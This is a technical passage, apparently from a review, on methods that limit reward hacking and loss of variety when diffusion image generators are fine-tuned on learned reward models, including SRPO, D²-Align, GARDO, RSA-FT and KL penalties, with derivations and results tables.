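| Fixed targets, damaging rewards removed | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

When each prompt had its own ceiling and all four rewards were kept, fewer pictures improved on every measure than with an ordinary weighted sum (7.4% against 13.4%), and more got worse on every measure. Removing the damaging rewards doubled the share that improved. These results suggest that weak reward models explain hacking better than ceilings do.

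The full method's 48.0% comes from the two rewards it kept training on. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor provide a more independent check, since it trained on none of them. It had the highest average score on all three, but the gains were small. PickScore, for example, rose from 22.74 to 22.82. In a blind comparison, ten annotators preferred its pictures to the weighted sum's 80% of the time, but to those of the model trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. The study reports no measure of variety.

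The method adds little training time. Making the 50 pictures per prompt took two hours, about 12% of total training time, and each training step took 3% longer. For someone not using the full method, the most useful parts are probably the regular visual check and being willing to drop a reward model in the middle of a run.

### Restraining only the suspicious pictures

The December 2025 paper *GARDO* (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) trains on one reward and uses disagreement among rewards to identify pictures whose scores look doubtful. It applies a KL penalty only to those pictures, on the reasoning that penalizing every picture also slows real improvements.

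To find doubtful pictures, the method ranks each batch by the training reward and by two auxiliary rewards, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score. Let w be the share of the batch that a picture beats on the training reward, and w_1 and w_2 its shares on the auxiliary rewards. Its uncertainty is

U = w − (w_1 + w_2) / 2

A picture that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the training reward, but higher than only 20% and 30% on the other two rewards, has U = 0.70. If those figures are 95%, 90% and 88%, U = 0.06. Using ranks allows rewards with different units to be compared. At the start of training, the penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest U, and this share changes slowly if uncertainty moves outside its recent range.

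The penalty normally measures distance from the base model. This method instead replaces that reference with a copy of the current model whenever the distance passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but it also removes any fixed limit on how far the model can drift from the base model over a long run.

A third component protects variety. For each prompt, this type of reinforcement learning generates 24 pictures and gives each an advantage, which is positive if the picture scored above the group's average. The method multiplies every positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image network DINOv3. An exact copy of another picture therefore gets no positive advantage, however high its score. The method leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual doesn't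 help a picture that scored below average.

The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, the group-based method behind Flow-GRPO. The table shows the results after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. Diversity is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, times 100.

| Model | GenEval (training reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
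| Untrained | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, weak penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 and PickScore both ended slightly below the untrained model's scores. ImageReward and the aesthetic score both rose, and *GARDO* counts them as unseen tests too, but the method uses them to decide which pictures to penalize. The diversity figure has a similar weakness because it is measured with DINOv3, which also supplies the diversity factor in training. When GARDO was used with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6, though training without a penalty reduced it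 further, to 11.8.

The researchers also compared the method with a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights of 0.8 for text rendering and 0.1 for each auxiliary reward. Training on the sum raised the text-rendering score more slowly, but the comparison doesn't show which approach allows less hacking at the same score.

All these experiments used reinforcement learning, but the test for doubtful pictures needs only scores, so it should also work with reward gradients. In a batch of four pictures, a rank can take only four values, so a small run would need to compare each picture with a stored list of recent scores for the same prompts. The diversity factor has no exact counterpart because reward-gradient training does not use advantages. Multiplying each picture's gradient by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour would be similar, but it would weaken the pull towards a repeated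 picture without pushing the pictures apart.

### Rewards for variety

Adding more rewards does not by itself prevent mode collapse. A sum or minimum of several scores is still one number per picture, so Jena and colleagues' proof applies to it, and the generator still maximizes its reward by repeating the picture with the highest combined score. A reward for variety has to depend on several pictures at once.

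Clark and colleagues' bonus for differences within a batch does this, but it also lowers the aesthetic score and makes the pictures overly stylised. Such a bonus rewards any difference, including an exaggerated style, and sets no target for how much variety is enough. A collection of real pictures can provide that target.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use FID to a set of real images as the reward, with the sign reversed so that a lower FID counts as better. If a generator collapses to one picture, the covariance of its features is zero, and the formula for FID reduces to

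‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₂)

where μ₁ describes the generated picture, and μ₂ and Σ₂ the real ones. Even if that picture sat exactly at the centre of the real images, the second term would remain, and it equals their entire variance. Too much variety raises FID as well, so this reward can't grow without limit as the pictures move apart.

FID normally needs about 50,000 pictures and gives one number for all of them. Li and colleagues use it to reward groups of 50 pictures. The generator first makes a reference set of 5,000 pictures, then makes 50 new ones that replace 50 old ones of the same classes. The FID of the altered set is the reward for the new pictures. Each round scores many such groups, and a policy-gradient update uses only the best quarter of them. The current model makes a new reference set every 10 steps.

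They tested this on SiT-XL/2, which generates pictures from ImageNet class labels rather than text prompts. Training for 450 steps, or about 20 hours on 16 GPUs, lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77. FID was the training reward, but a similar distance based on another network, DINOv2, also fell, from 230 to 165. A model trained on ImageReward until its score stopped rising had an FID of 34.26, and its pictures showed little variety and strange rainbow patterns.

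Training used a sampler that adds random noise at each step, and the gains were negligible with a deterministic sampler, which is a serious limitation for anyone using DDIM. Li and colleagues got around this by using the same reward to choose how to average eight saved checkpoints of another model, EDM2, instead of updating the generator's weights. This works with a deterministic sampler, but it lowered FID only from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest version and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next.

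Using FID as a reward in text-to-image training would raise further problems, because there are rarely many real pictures for a single prompt. If the reference set pooled pictures from many prompts, each prompt could collapse to one picture while the whole set still looked varied. Pictures from the base model could serve as the reference for each prompt, but FID would then also penalise changes of style that people want. Li and colleagues also trained on FID instead of a preference score, so their results don't show how well it would protect variety alongside a second reward that reduces it.

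## Correcting or hardening the reward model

Combining rewards reduces the influence of each scorer's errors but does not correct them. The alternative is to change the scorer, or how training uses it, so that following its gradient leads to fewer exploits.

### Dropout in the scorer

An early attempt to harden the reward model used dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units each time the network runs. An exploit that depends on a few units should then fail most of the time. In 2023, Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a generator on the LAION aesthetic score with 95% dropout in the scorer, and the generator still collapsed.

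Jena and colleagues explain why. If m stands for the units that happen to stay active, training over many steps maximises the average

r̄(x) = E_m[r(x, m)]

This average also gives each picture a single score, and some picture scores highest, so their proof applies to r̄ as it does to r.

Dropout may not change the LAION predictor's average score. The predictor's scoring head is linear, so the score is a weighted sum Σ w_i f_i of image features. With 95% dropout, each feature has a 1 in 20 chance of staying active, and the usual implementation multiplies the remaining ones by 20. Each feature therefore still averages f_i, and the average score equals the original one. Dropout in that head only adds noise to the gradient, which has a mean of w_i and a variance of 19w_i² for each feature. Dropout inside the CLIP network would change the average score, but only into another fixed reward.

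The same limit applies to any corrected reward model that scores images one at a time, though a correction can make the highest-scoring image better and slow the loss of diversity.

### Rewarding the difference between two prompts

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, leave the scorer's weights alone and change the text that goes into it. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. Their method, SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), scores each picture twice, with a wanted phrase such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and then with an unwanted one such as "CG render". If f(x) is the picture's vector and C_1 and C_2 are the vectors of the two prompts, the reward is

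r = f(x)·C_1 − f(x)·C_2 = f(x)·(C_1 − C_2)

If a red tint raises the score by 0.02 with either phrase, it doesn't change the difference between the two scores, so training doesn't push the generator toward it.

The subtraction also cancels much of what the two prompts have in common, such as the raccoon and the dishes. A second version of the reward avoids this:

r = f(x)·[(1 − k) C_2 + k C_1]

The two weights add up to one, so anything the prompts share still counts in full, and a k above 1 strengthens the difference between the phrases.

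The other half of the method lets early sampling steps learn from the reward. ReFL can only use late steps, because a clean image predicted from a very noisy latent is too blurry to score. Shen and colleagues first generate a finished picture x_0 and add noise ε that they have drawn themselves, which gives x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε. The network then predicts the noise, but training uses this prediction for only a small part of the noise, Δσ, and removes the rest with the known ε:

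x̂_0 = [x_t − Δσ ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ) ε] / α_t

Substituting the formula for x_t gives

x̂_0 = x_0 + (Δσ / α_t)(ε − ε_θ)

The network's prediction error in the picture is multiplied by Δσ/α_t, compared with σ_t/α_t in ordinary one-step prediction. For a latent that is 95% noise and 5% picture, the ordinary factor is 19, while with Δσ = 0.025 the factor is 0.5. The scorer therefore receives a fairly clean picture even at the start of sampling, and the gradient passes through the network only once.

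Reward hacking seems to depend partly on which steps receive the gradient. Shen and colleagues trained with PickScore on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, on the least noisy quarter, or on all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting pictures and marked the one that was least detailed or most overprocessed. Pictures from training on the least noisy quarter alone were marked clearly more often. The final method therefore gives less weight to the late, less noisy steps. Short backpropagation depths train on exactly those steps, which is another drawback of using them.

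The main comparison uses FLUX.1-dev trained on HPS-v2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last three columns show how often a picture got the top rating. "Known noise only" uses the ordinary reward without the paired prompts.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
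| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Known noise only | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Every method that raised the HPS-v2.1 score got a lower overall rating than the untrained model. SRPO did not change the score but got a much higher rating. Recovering the image from known noise alone did not improve the ratings, so the improvement must depend on the paired prompts.

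Part of that improvement may come from asking for realism rather than from removing a bias, because SRPO's reward explicitly included the quality the raters were looking for and the other rewards did not. Shen and colleagues partly checked this by adding realism words to the untrained model's prompts for 200 photographs, and the SRPO model still did much better.

The method works only with words that the scorer has learned. "Cyberpunk" is rare in HPSv2's training prompts, and training towards it produced grid-like artefacts, so a badly chosen phrase can create a new exploit. A scorer without a text input, such as an aesthetic predictor, has no prompt to vary, so Shen and colleagues instead subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the picture. They support this only with example pictures.

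### Learning the correction

D²-Align (Directional Decoupling Alignment) replaces the hand-picked words with a learned vector. Chen and colleagues released it in December 2025, and the computer-vision conference CVPR lists it among its 2026 papers. It builds on their observation that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers HPS-v2.1's score for a glossy picture. Someone has to find the right words, and the vocabulary offers only a limited set of directions in the scorer's text-embedding space, whereas a learned vector can point in any direction.

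Let e be the vector that HPS-v2.1's text encoder gives to the prompt, scaled to length 1, and let b be the vector to learn. The method first shifts e in both directions:

e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

It then starts at e₋ and moves past e₊, with a guidance scale ω of 1.5:

ẽ = e₋ + ω (e₊ − e₋)

The corrected reward is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and ẽ. This has the same form as SRPO's second formula, with e₊ and e₋ in place of the two phrased prompts and ω in place of k.

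Training has two stages:

1. The generator stays frozen and makes pictures, and the optimiser adjusts b to maximise their corrected reward. This takes 3,000 steps, although b already works well after about 2,000.
2. Now b stays frozen, and the generator trains on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The reward gradient passes back through one denoising step, using the same known-noise method as SRPO.

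The second stage is unusually short. Most of the steps go into learning b, a single vector that other runs on the same scorer can reuse.

### Why should maximising a score remove its bias?

The first stage seems backwards. "Realistic" is useful because it lowers the score of a glossy picture, but b is the vector that raises scores as much as possible. The objective has no term for gloss, and no one labels any pictures.

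The formulas give a partial answer. If b is short and at right angles to e, then e₊ is close to e + b and e₋ is close to e − b, so

ẽ ≈ e + (2ω − 1) b = e + 2b

With f again standing for the picture's vector, the corrected reward is approximately

f·e + 2 f·b

The modified score is the original score plus a bonus for pictures whose vectors point along b. In the first stage, the pictures come from the base model, and their average bonus grows fastest when b points towards their average vector. The learned b should therefore lean towards the base model's typical picture. The second stage then rewards the generator for staying close to that typical picture. If glossy pictures lie further away, they receive a smaller bonus.

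This would make the correction a mild pull towards the base model rather than a detector of bias. It would also carry over any gloss the base model already has. Chen and colleagues don't derive the effect this way. They say they identified the direction empirically, and they justify it by its results.

The same b applies to every prompt, so it can't correct a bias that occurs only with, say, line drawings. The objective also doesn't limit the length of b. If b were much longer than e, ẽ would point almost exactly along b, and the score would barely depend on the prompt.

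### Results of the learned correction

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with each method and measured requested variety with their benchmark, DivGenBench. The last row shows DanceGRPO with their learned vector and otherwise unchanged settings. Higher values are better except for identity, where lower is better.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
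| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with learned vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align scores best of the four separate methods on every measure of variety, and it also beats the untrained model on all of them. Its held-out quality scores also rose, ImageReward from 1.670 to 1.771 and PickScore from 0.240 to 0.246. Only its GenEval score ended below the untrained model's. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP similarity as a second reward, GenEval recovered to 0.660, but the HPS-v2.1 score rose by only 0.004.

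The comparison is less clear because the methods did not reach the same training reward. D²-Align gained 0.033 on HPS-v2.1, while DanceGRPO gained 0.051 and Flow-GRPO 0.057. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also trained for 300 steps, compared with 20 for D²-Align, although a step means something different in each method. Some of their extra damage may come from having optimised the score further.

Using the vector inside DanceGRPO is a better test of the correction because the algorithm stays the same. But the corrected run kept only 18% of the HPS-v2.1 gain, and an ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at a score of 0.319 might also have lost little variety. Early stopping is less likely to explain why style, layout and tone ended above the untrained model's values. In Chen and colleagues' own method, the learned vector also gave better results than either no correction or hand-picked words.

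In their blind comparison of five models, where random choice would give each model 20%, people preferred D²-Align's picture overall 48.2% of the time. It won 52.2% of the votes for fit to the prompt, 29.0% for colour and 61.7% for detail, where SRPO came second with 16.5%. In the separate study of variety, it received 37.3% of the votes for style, 35.2% for identity and 33.7% for tone.

SRPO's results depend on who tested it. Shen and colleagues found that it left ImageReward almost unchanged, while Chen and colleagues measured a fall from 1.670 to 1.533. Each group also found that people preferred its own method by a wide margin. An independent comparison at equal training reward would be more convincing than either result.

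### Flattening the reward

The methods described so far change the direction in which the score rises. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to remove narrow peaks in the score instead. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on a classifier. If a picture's high score disappears after a small change to its pixels, the score probably doesn't reflect anything a person would notice.

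Their method, RSA-FT, replaces each picture's score with the lowest score nearby:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

Suppose an exploit scores 5, but a small change can lower its score to 0. A good picture scores 1, and no small change lowers its score below 0.9. The flattened scores are 0 and 0.9, so the good picture now ranks higher.

Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so training takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

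δ = −ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖

It then scores x + δ and uses the gradient at that point. To a first approximation, the new reward is r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, which is the old reward minus a penalty for steepness.

RSA-FT similarly shifts the generator's weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, generates the picture with the shifted weights, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. The extra generation and backward pass roughly double the computation per update.

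As evidence that sharpness matters, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked how far one such step lowered the score. During training, this drop correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because any two quantities that drift steadily will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

They tested RSA-FT with four methods that use true reward gradients. DRTune, the only one new here, sends the gradient to about one sampling step in ten, spread across the chain. The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts. The untrained model scores 23.57 on HPS-v2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

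| Method | HPS-v2.1, ordinary | HPS-v2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, ordinary | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT (K = 1) | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

RSA-FT raised the held-out PickScore in every case, but it also raised the score used for training. If it worked only by blocking exploits, the training score should have stayed level or fallen. AlignProp showed by far the largest gain. Without RSA-FT, it had barely improved its training score, and its PickScore had dropped below the untrained model's. This looks more like failed optimisation than reward hacking, so RSA-FT may help partly by making unstable gradients more reliable.

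With the other three methods, the ordinary version already had a higher PickScore than the untrained model, and flattening added little. The gains were also small on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3 with ReFL, flattening raised PickScore from 22.37 to 22.41, while the untrained model scored 22.40. Seventeen people compared pictures and preferred those made with RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

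Flattening does not necessarily protect variety. In the earlier example of a generator with one variable, the reward −(x − a)²/2 becomes

r̃(x) = −(|x − a| + ρ)² / 2

This curve has a pointed tip at a, where the original was rounded. Its average curvature is −1 − 2ρp(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the outputs at a, so the outputs draw together slightly faster than with the original. Taking the lowest nearby score removes narrow peaks but sharpens the tip of a broad one.

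For real pictures, Kim and Sim measured distance from the base model's images (FID) rather than variety. Flattening lowered this distance from 76.36 to 48.70 with ReFL but raised it from 88.82 to 92.92 with DRTune.

### Larger reward models

A reward model with fewer errors gives the generator less to exploit, and a larger network trained on more data should make fewer errors. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardDance* with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters, built on a network that takes both images and text as input. They used ReFL, so the reward gradient passed through the reward model into the generator.

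The scorer compares two pictures instead of scoring each one on its own. It receives the prompt, a list of criteria, a good reference picture and the new picture, and answers whether the new one is better. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes". The base model makes up to 16 pictures per prompt, and the scorer picks the best ones as references.

People then checked whether the trained generators' pictures contained what the prompts described. The score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 67.0 without reward training to 70.7 with the 1-billion-parameter scorer and 73.6 with the 26-billion-parameter one. The score for Seedream 3.0, a generator from ByteDance, rose from 74.1 to 74.9 with the smaller scorer and 84.8 with the larger one. The larger scorer also agreed with human choices on unfamiliar pictures 80.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the smallest.

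Changing the scoring method also improved results, as did increasing the scorer's size. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer and FLUX.1-dev, an ordinary numerical score gave a result of 70.8, a yes-or-no question about a single picture gave 71.6, and a comparison with a reference gave 73.0. The total gain of 2.2 points is about a third as large as the gain from the whole reward training.

Wu, Gao and colleagues also claim that large scorers resist reward hacking and mode collapse. Rewards varied widely until late in training with the 26-billion-parameter scorer, but the variation almost disappeared with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter scorers. They treat this variation as a sign that the generator still produces diverse pictures.

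Variation in the reward is a poor measure of variety in the pictures, though. A generator that always made the same picture for a given prompt would still get different rewards for different prompts. The reward is also a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If a small scorer gives every picture 0.99, the rewards hardly vary, however different the pictures are. Comparing several pictures for the same prompt would show whether they vary.

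The upper limit on the reward may itself help. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, the gradient of P, the probability of "yes", contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99. The gradient on a picture therefore becomes very small once "yes" is nearly certain, while the gradient from HPSv2 persists. This limits how far training can take an exploit, but an exploit that gets a confident "yes" is still rewarded.

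*HPSv3* relies more on better data. Its developers collected 1.17 million comparisons, with 9 to 19 annotators judging most pairs, and included 57,759 high-quality photographs. On average, 76.5% of annotators agreed on a pair, compared with 59.9% for HPSv2's data. Older scorers trained almost entirely on generated pictures. A scorer also trained on good photographs could learn that a glossy rendering is not the best answer to a request for a photo.

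The network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each score instead of one number. When σ is large, the predicted chance that one picture beats another moves towards one half, so pairs with doubtful labels have less influence on training. σ may fail to warn of reward hacking, because it reflects doubt about pictures like those in the training data and is not guaranteed to be large for an exploit unlike any of them.

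The HPSv3 paper uses its reward model to pick the best of several images over repeated rounds, which sends no gradient to the generator. This is an easier task for the reward model than reward-gradient training, because it only has to rank images that an ordinary generator makes anyway.

### Realism detectors as rewards

Another option is to replace preference rewards with rewards from detectors, which estimate whether a picture is a real photograph or a generated one. Pan and colleagues describe RealGen as a method that does this because detector rewards match photographic realism better. Oversaturated colours and plastic-looking skin should lower the reward, since they are signs that a picture was generated.

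Such a reward suits requests for photographs but not for watercolours. A realistic picture of the wrong animal could still pass, so the detector would need to be combined with a reward for matching the prompt. The detector is also an image classifier, like the one that rewarded cat-like fur on mice. Training on its gradient can add pixel patterns typical of camera images, such as grain, that raise the detector's score without making the scene more believable. Results from training on one detector therefore need checking with another, built on a different network. Pan and colleagues used detectors only as a check in their experiments.

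### Retraining the scorer on exploits

The generator will eventually produce pictures that fool any fixed scorer, including a fixed detector. The direct remedy is to train the scorer on those pictures. After a short training run, people compare the generator's new pictures with the base model's for the same prompts. The scorer is retrained with their choices added to its data, and the generator then trains again on the updated score.

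The usual loss for such pairs is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected picture, and σ here is the logistic function. Its gradient is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(r_w − r_l))

If an exploit scores 5 units higher than the better picture, this factor is 0.993, so the correction to the scorer is almost as strong as it can be. Once the better picture scores 5 units higher, the factor is 0.007 and the correction is close to zero. Retraining therefore concentrates on exploits that still work.

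Labelling takes most of the effort. Suppose one round uses 2,000 pairs and ten people spend ten seconds on each. That makes 20,000 judgements and about 56 hours of work, not counting the time to train the annotators or check their answers. Each round also covers only the exploits that have already appeared, and the next run may produce others. The updated reward model's scores are not comparable with the old ones, so comparing rounds requires a held-out reward that stays fixed.

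Labelling could be automated by marking every picture from the trained generator as rejected, but the reward model would then learn to reject real improvements along with the exploits.

Kim and Sim consider a robust scorer for human preferences impractical because it would need a more powerful network and more labelled data, so they flatten the existing score instead. They also cite a 2022 paper by Kawar and colleagues that supports hardening. When a classifier's gradient steered the sampling of images, a classifier trained on adversarial examples damaged image quality less than an ordinary one. However, class labels are much cheaper to collect than preferences, and adversarial training doesn't need new labels, because a barely visible change to a picture of a cat doesn't change its label.

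One of the rewards in Ba and colleagues' experiments, HP, is an example of a scorer retrained on better pictures. According to Shen and colleagues, Ba's group fine-tuned its reward models on a large set of high-quality images because existing models favoured pictures with little detail. In the later experiments with DRaFT-K, training on HP alone improved all four scores more often than training on HPSv2 alone, but it also made all four worse slightly more often.

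## Keeping the model close to its starting point during training

Any fixed scorer has errors that the generator can exploit, and retraining the scorer takes many hours of human judgement. A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from the base model without changing the scorer. It also adds the second term that the objective needs if Jena and colleagues are right about the collapse in diversity.

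### The target of a KL penalty

Take a single prompt again, and let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x. Training with a penalty of weight λ looks for the p that maximises

E[r] − λ KL(p ‖ p_base), with KL(p ‖ p_base) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / p_base(x)] dx

The KL divergence is zero if the trained model produces each image as often as the base model does, and it rises as the trained model favours images that the base model rarely makes. It is infinite if the trained model produces only one image, so a complete collapse can no longer be the best solution.

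As in the earlier proof, a Lagrange multiplier β makes the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to p(x) is zero for every image:

r(x) − λ log [p(x) / p_base(x)] − λ − β = 0

Solving for p(x) and collecting the constants in Z gives

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x) / λ) / Z

The target is therefore the base model's own distribution, reweighted towards high scores. In the earlier example, a generator drew three pictures of a sailor equally often, with scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The table shows the probability of each picture under p*.

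| λ | Picture scoring 0.30 | Picture scoring 0.29 | Picture scoring 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

The same penalty can be far too weak or too strong, depending on how widely the scores vary. If a paper reports HPSv2 as 27 instead of 0.27, its penalty weight λ has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

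The formula also shows that a KL penalty strongly restrains flaws the base model rarely produces, but only weakly restrains common ones such as a glossy finish. Suppose the base model makes a certain kind of flawed picture once in a billion attempts. Such pictures must score about 21λ higher than ordinary ones before p* produces both equally often, because the natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7. With λ = 0.01, that is a lead of 0.21 on HPSv2, more than twice the whole gain that Clark and colleagues got from training on that score. If one in ten of the base model's pictures already has the flaw, a lead of 2.2λ is enough.

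### The one-variable generator with a penalty

The generator with one variable, x = μ + σz, makes the trade-off exact. The base model has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the reward is −(x − a)²/2. Inserting both into the formula for p* gives

p*(x) ∝ exp[−x²/2 − (x − a)²/(2λ)]

This is another bell curve, with

μ = a / (1 + λ) and σ = √(λ / (1 + λ))

With λ = 1/3, training ends with the typical output at μ = 0.75a and the variety at σ = 0.5. The next table uses a = 2, as before.

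| λ | μ | σ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.10 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Base model | 0 | 1.00 | −2.50 |

A penalty of 1/3 keeps half the variety and still achieves nine tenths of the possible gain in reward.

The training steps show how the penalty stops the collapse. With a step size of 0.1, they become

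μ ← μ + 0.1 [a − μ − λμ]

σ ← σ + 0.1 [−σ − λσ + λ/σ]

The last term, λ/σ, grows as σ shrinks. However small λ is, this term eventually balances the reward's effect of reducing σ, and σ settles at that value. If λ is very small, this happens only after most of the variety is lost.

### Computing the penalty for a diffusion model

No one can calculate p(x) for a finished picture, because that would require adding up all the paths by which the sampler could reach it. Jena and colleagues use an upper bound instead, the sum of the KL divergences at the individual sampling steps. If the sampler adds random noise of standard deviation s_t at each step, the next latent follows a bell curve around a mean m that the network predicts. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is

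‖m_θ − m_base‖² / (2 s_t²)

For a given noisy latent, the two means differ only because the two networks predict different noise. Each step's charge is therefore a constant times the squared difference between the predictions. Jena and colleagues drop these constants and minimise

−r(x_0, c) + λ Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_base(x_t, c, t)‖²

The software runs the network twice on the same latent, first with the adapter on and then with it off. This requires no second copy of the model, but each penalized step needs an extra forward pass.

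The formula for p* holds for the true KL divergence, so it is only a guide for the simplified sum, which drops the constants. The mismatch is larger with DDIM, which Jena and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.4. DDIM adds no noise, so s_t is zero and the true per-step divergence is infinite whenever the predictions differ. The squared difference is still a sensible measure of distance, but it no longer bounds a KL divergence.

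The penalty is weakened more seriously when its gradient reaches only the end of the sampling chain. Jena and colleagues follow DRaFT-K and send the gradient of the whole loss, including the penalty, through only the last K steps. All their runs used K = 1 with 25 sampling steps, so 24 of the 25 terms in the penalty's sum had no effect on the weights. The remaining term compares the trained model with the base model on an almost clean latent, when the pose and layout are already fixed. A model could draw every astronaut in the same pose and incur very little penalty from this term, as long as it finished each picture much as the base model would. The penalty still constrains the early steps somewhat, but only because all steps use the same weights.

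Penalizing drift from the starting model in the early steps doesn't require a long gradient path. The training code can pick a step at random, treat the latent there as a constant, and compare the trained model's prediction with the starting model's. The gradient then passes through the network only once, whichever step is picked.

### Finding a value for λ

In 2024 Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2 with eight values of λ (0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50). Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so testing all eight values for one model and one reward took 256 GPU-hours.

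No single value of λ suited both models. SDXL's images, judged by eye, were best at λ = 10 with either reward, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down during training at that value and produced its best images at λ = 0.1. The two networks have a similar design and differ mainly in size, so a λ that worked for one model can be wrong by a factor of 100 for another.

The one-variable generator suggests a possible reason why a stronger pull towards the base model can break a model. With a step size of 0.1, σ settles at its target only if λ is below 9. Above that, σ swings back and forth, overshooting the target by more each time. A smaller step size would prevent this. Jena and colleagues kept the learning rate at 2.5e-4 in all runs, so the breakdown may have occurred because strong penalties need smaller steps, not because Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't tolerate them. They also clipped their gradients,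 which limits overshooting, so this explanation remains a guess.

The formula for p* can narrow the search for λ. If the base model's scores for one prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s_r, reweighting by exp(r/λ) raises the average score by s_r²/λ. That is a gain of one standard deviation when λ equals s_r, and three when λ is a third of s_r. Scoring 50 base-model pictures for each of a few prompts is enough to estimate s_r. The simplified penalty has a different scale, so this works best for comparing rewards. If PickScore varies twice as much as HPSv2 for the same model, a sensible first guess is to double λ for PickScore.

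### When the base model is a poor anchor

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including those that people want. Jena and colleagues call this conflict reference mismatch, a term they take from a 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues. The base model learned from unfiltered web images, while people may prefer pictures with features that are rare in such images.

In the one-variable example, the trained model stops short of the preferred output by aλ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/3, the shortfall is 0.5 if a = 2 and 1.5 if a = 6, although the variety σ is the same in both cases. The same protection therefore gives up more improvement when people's preferences are further from the base model's outputs.

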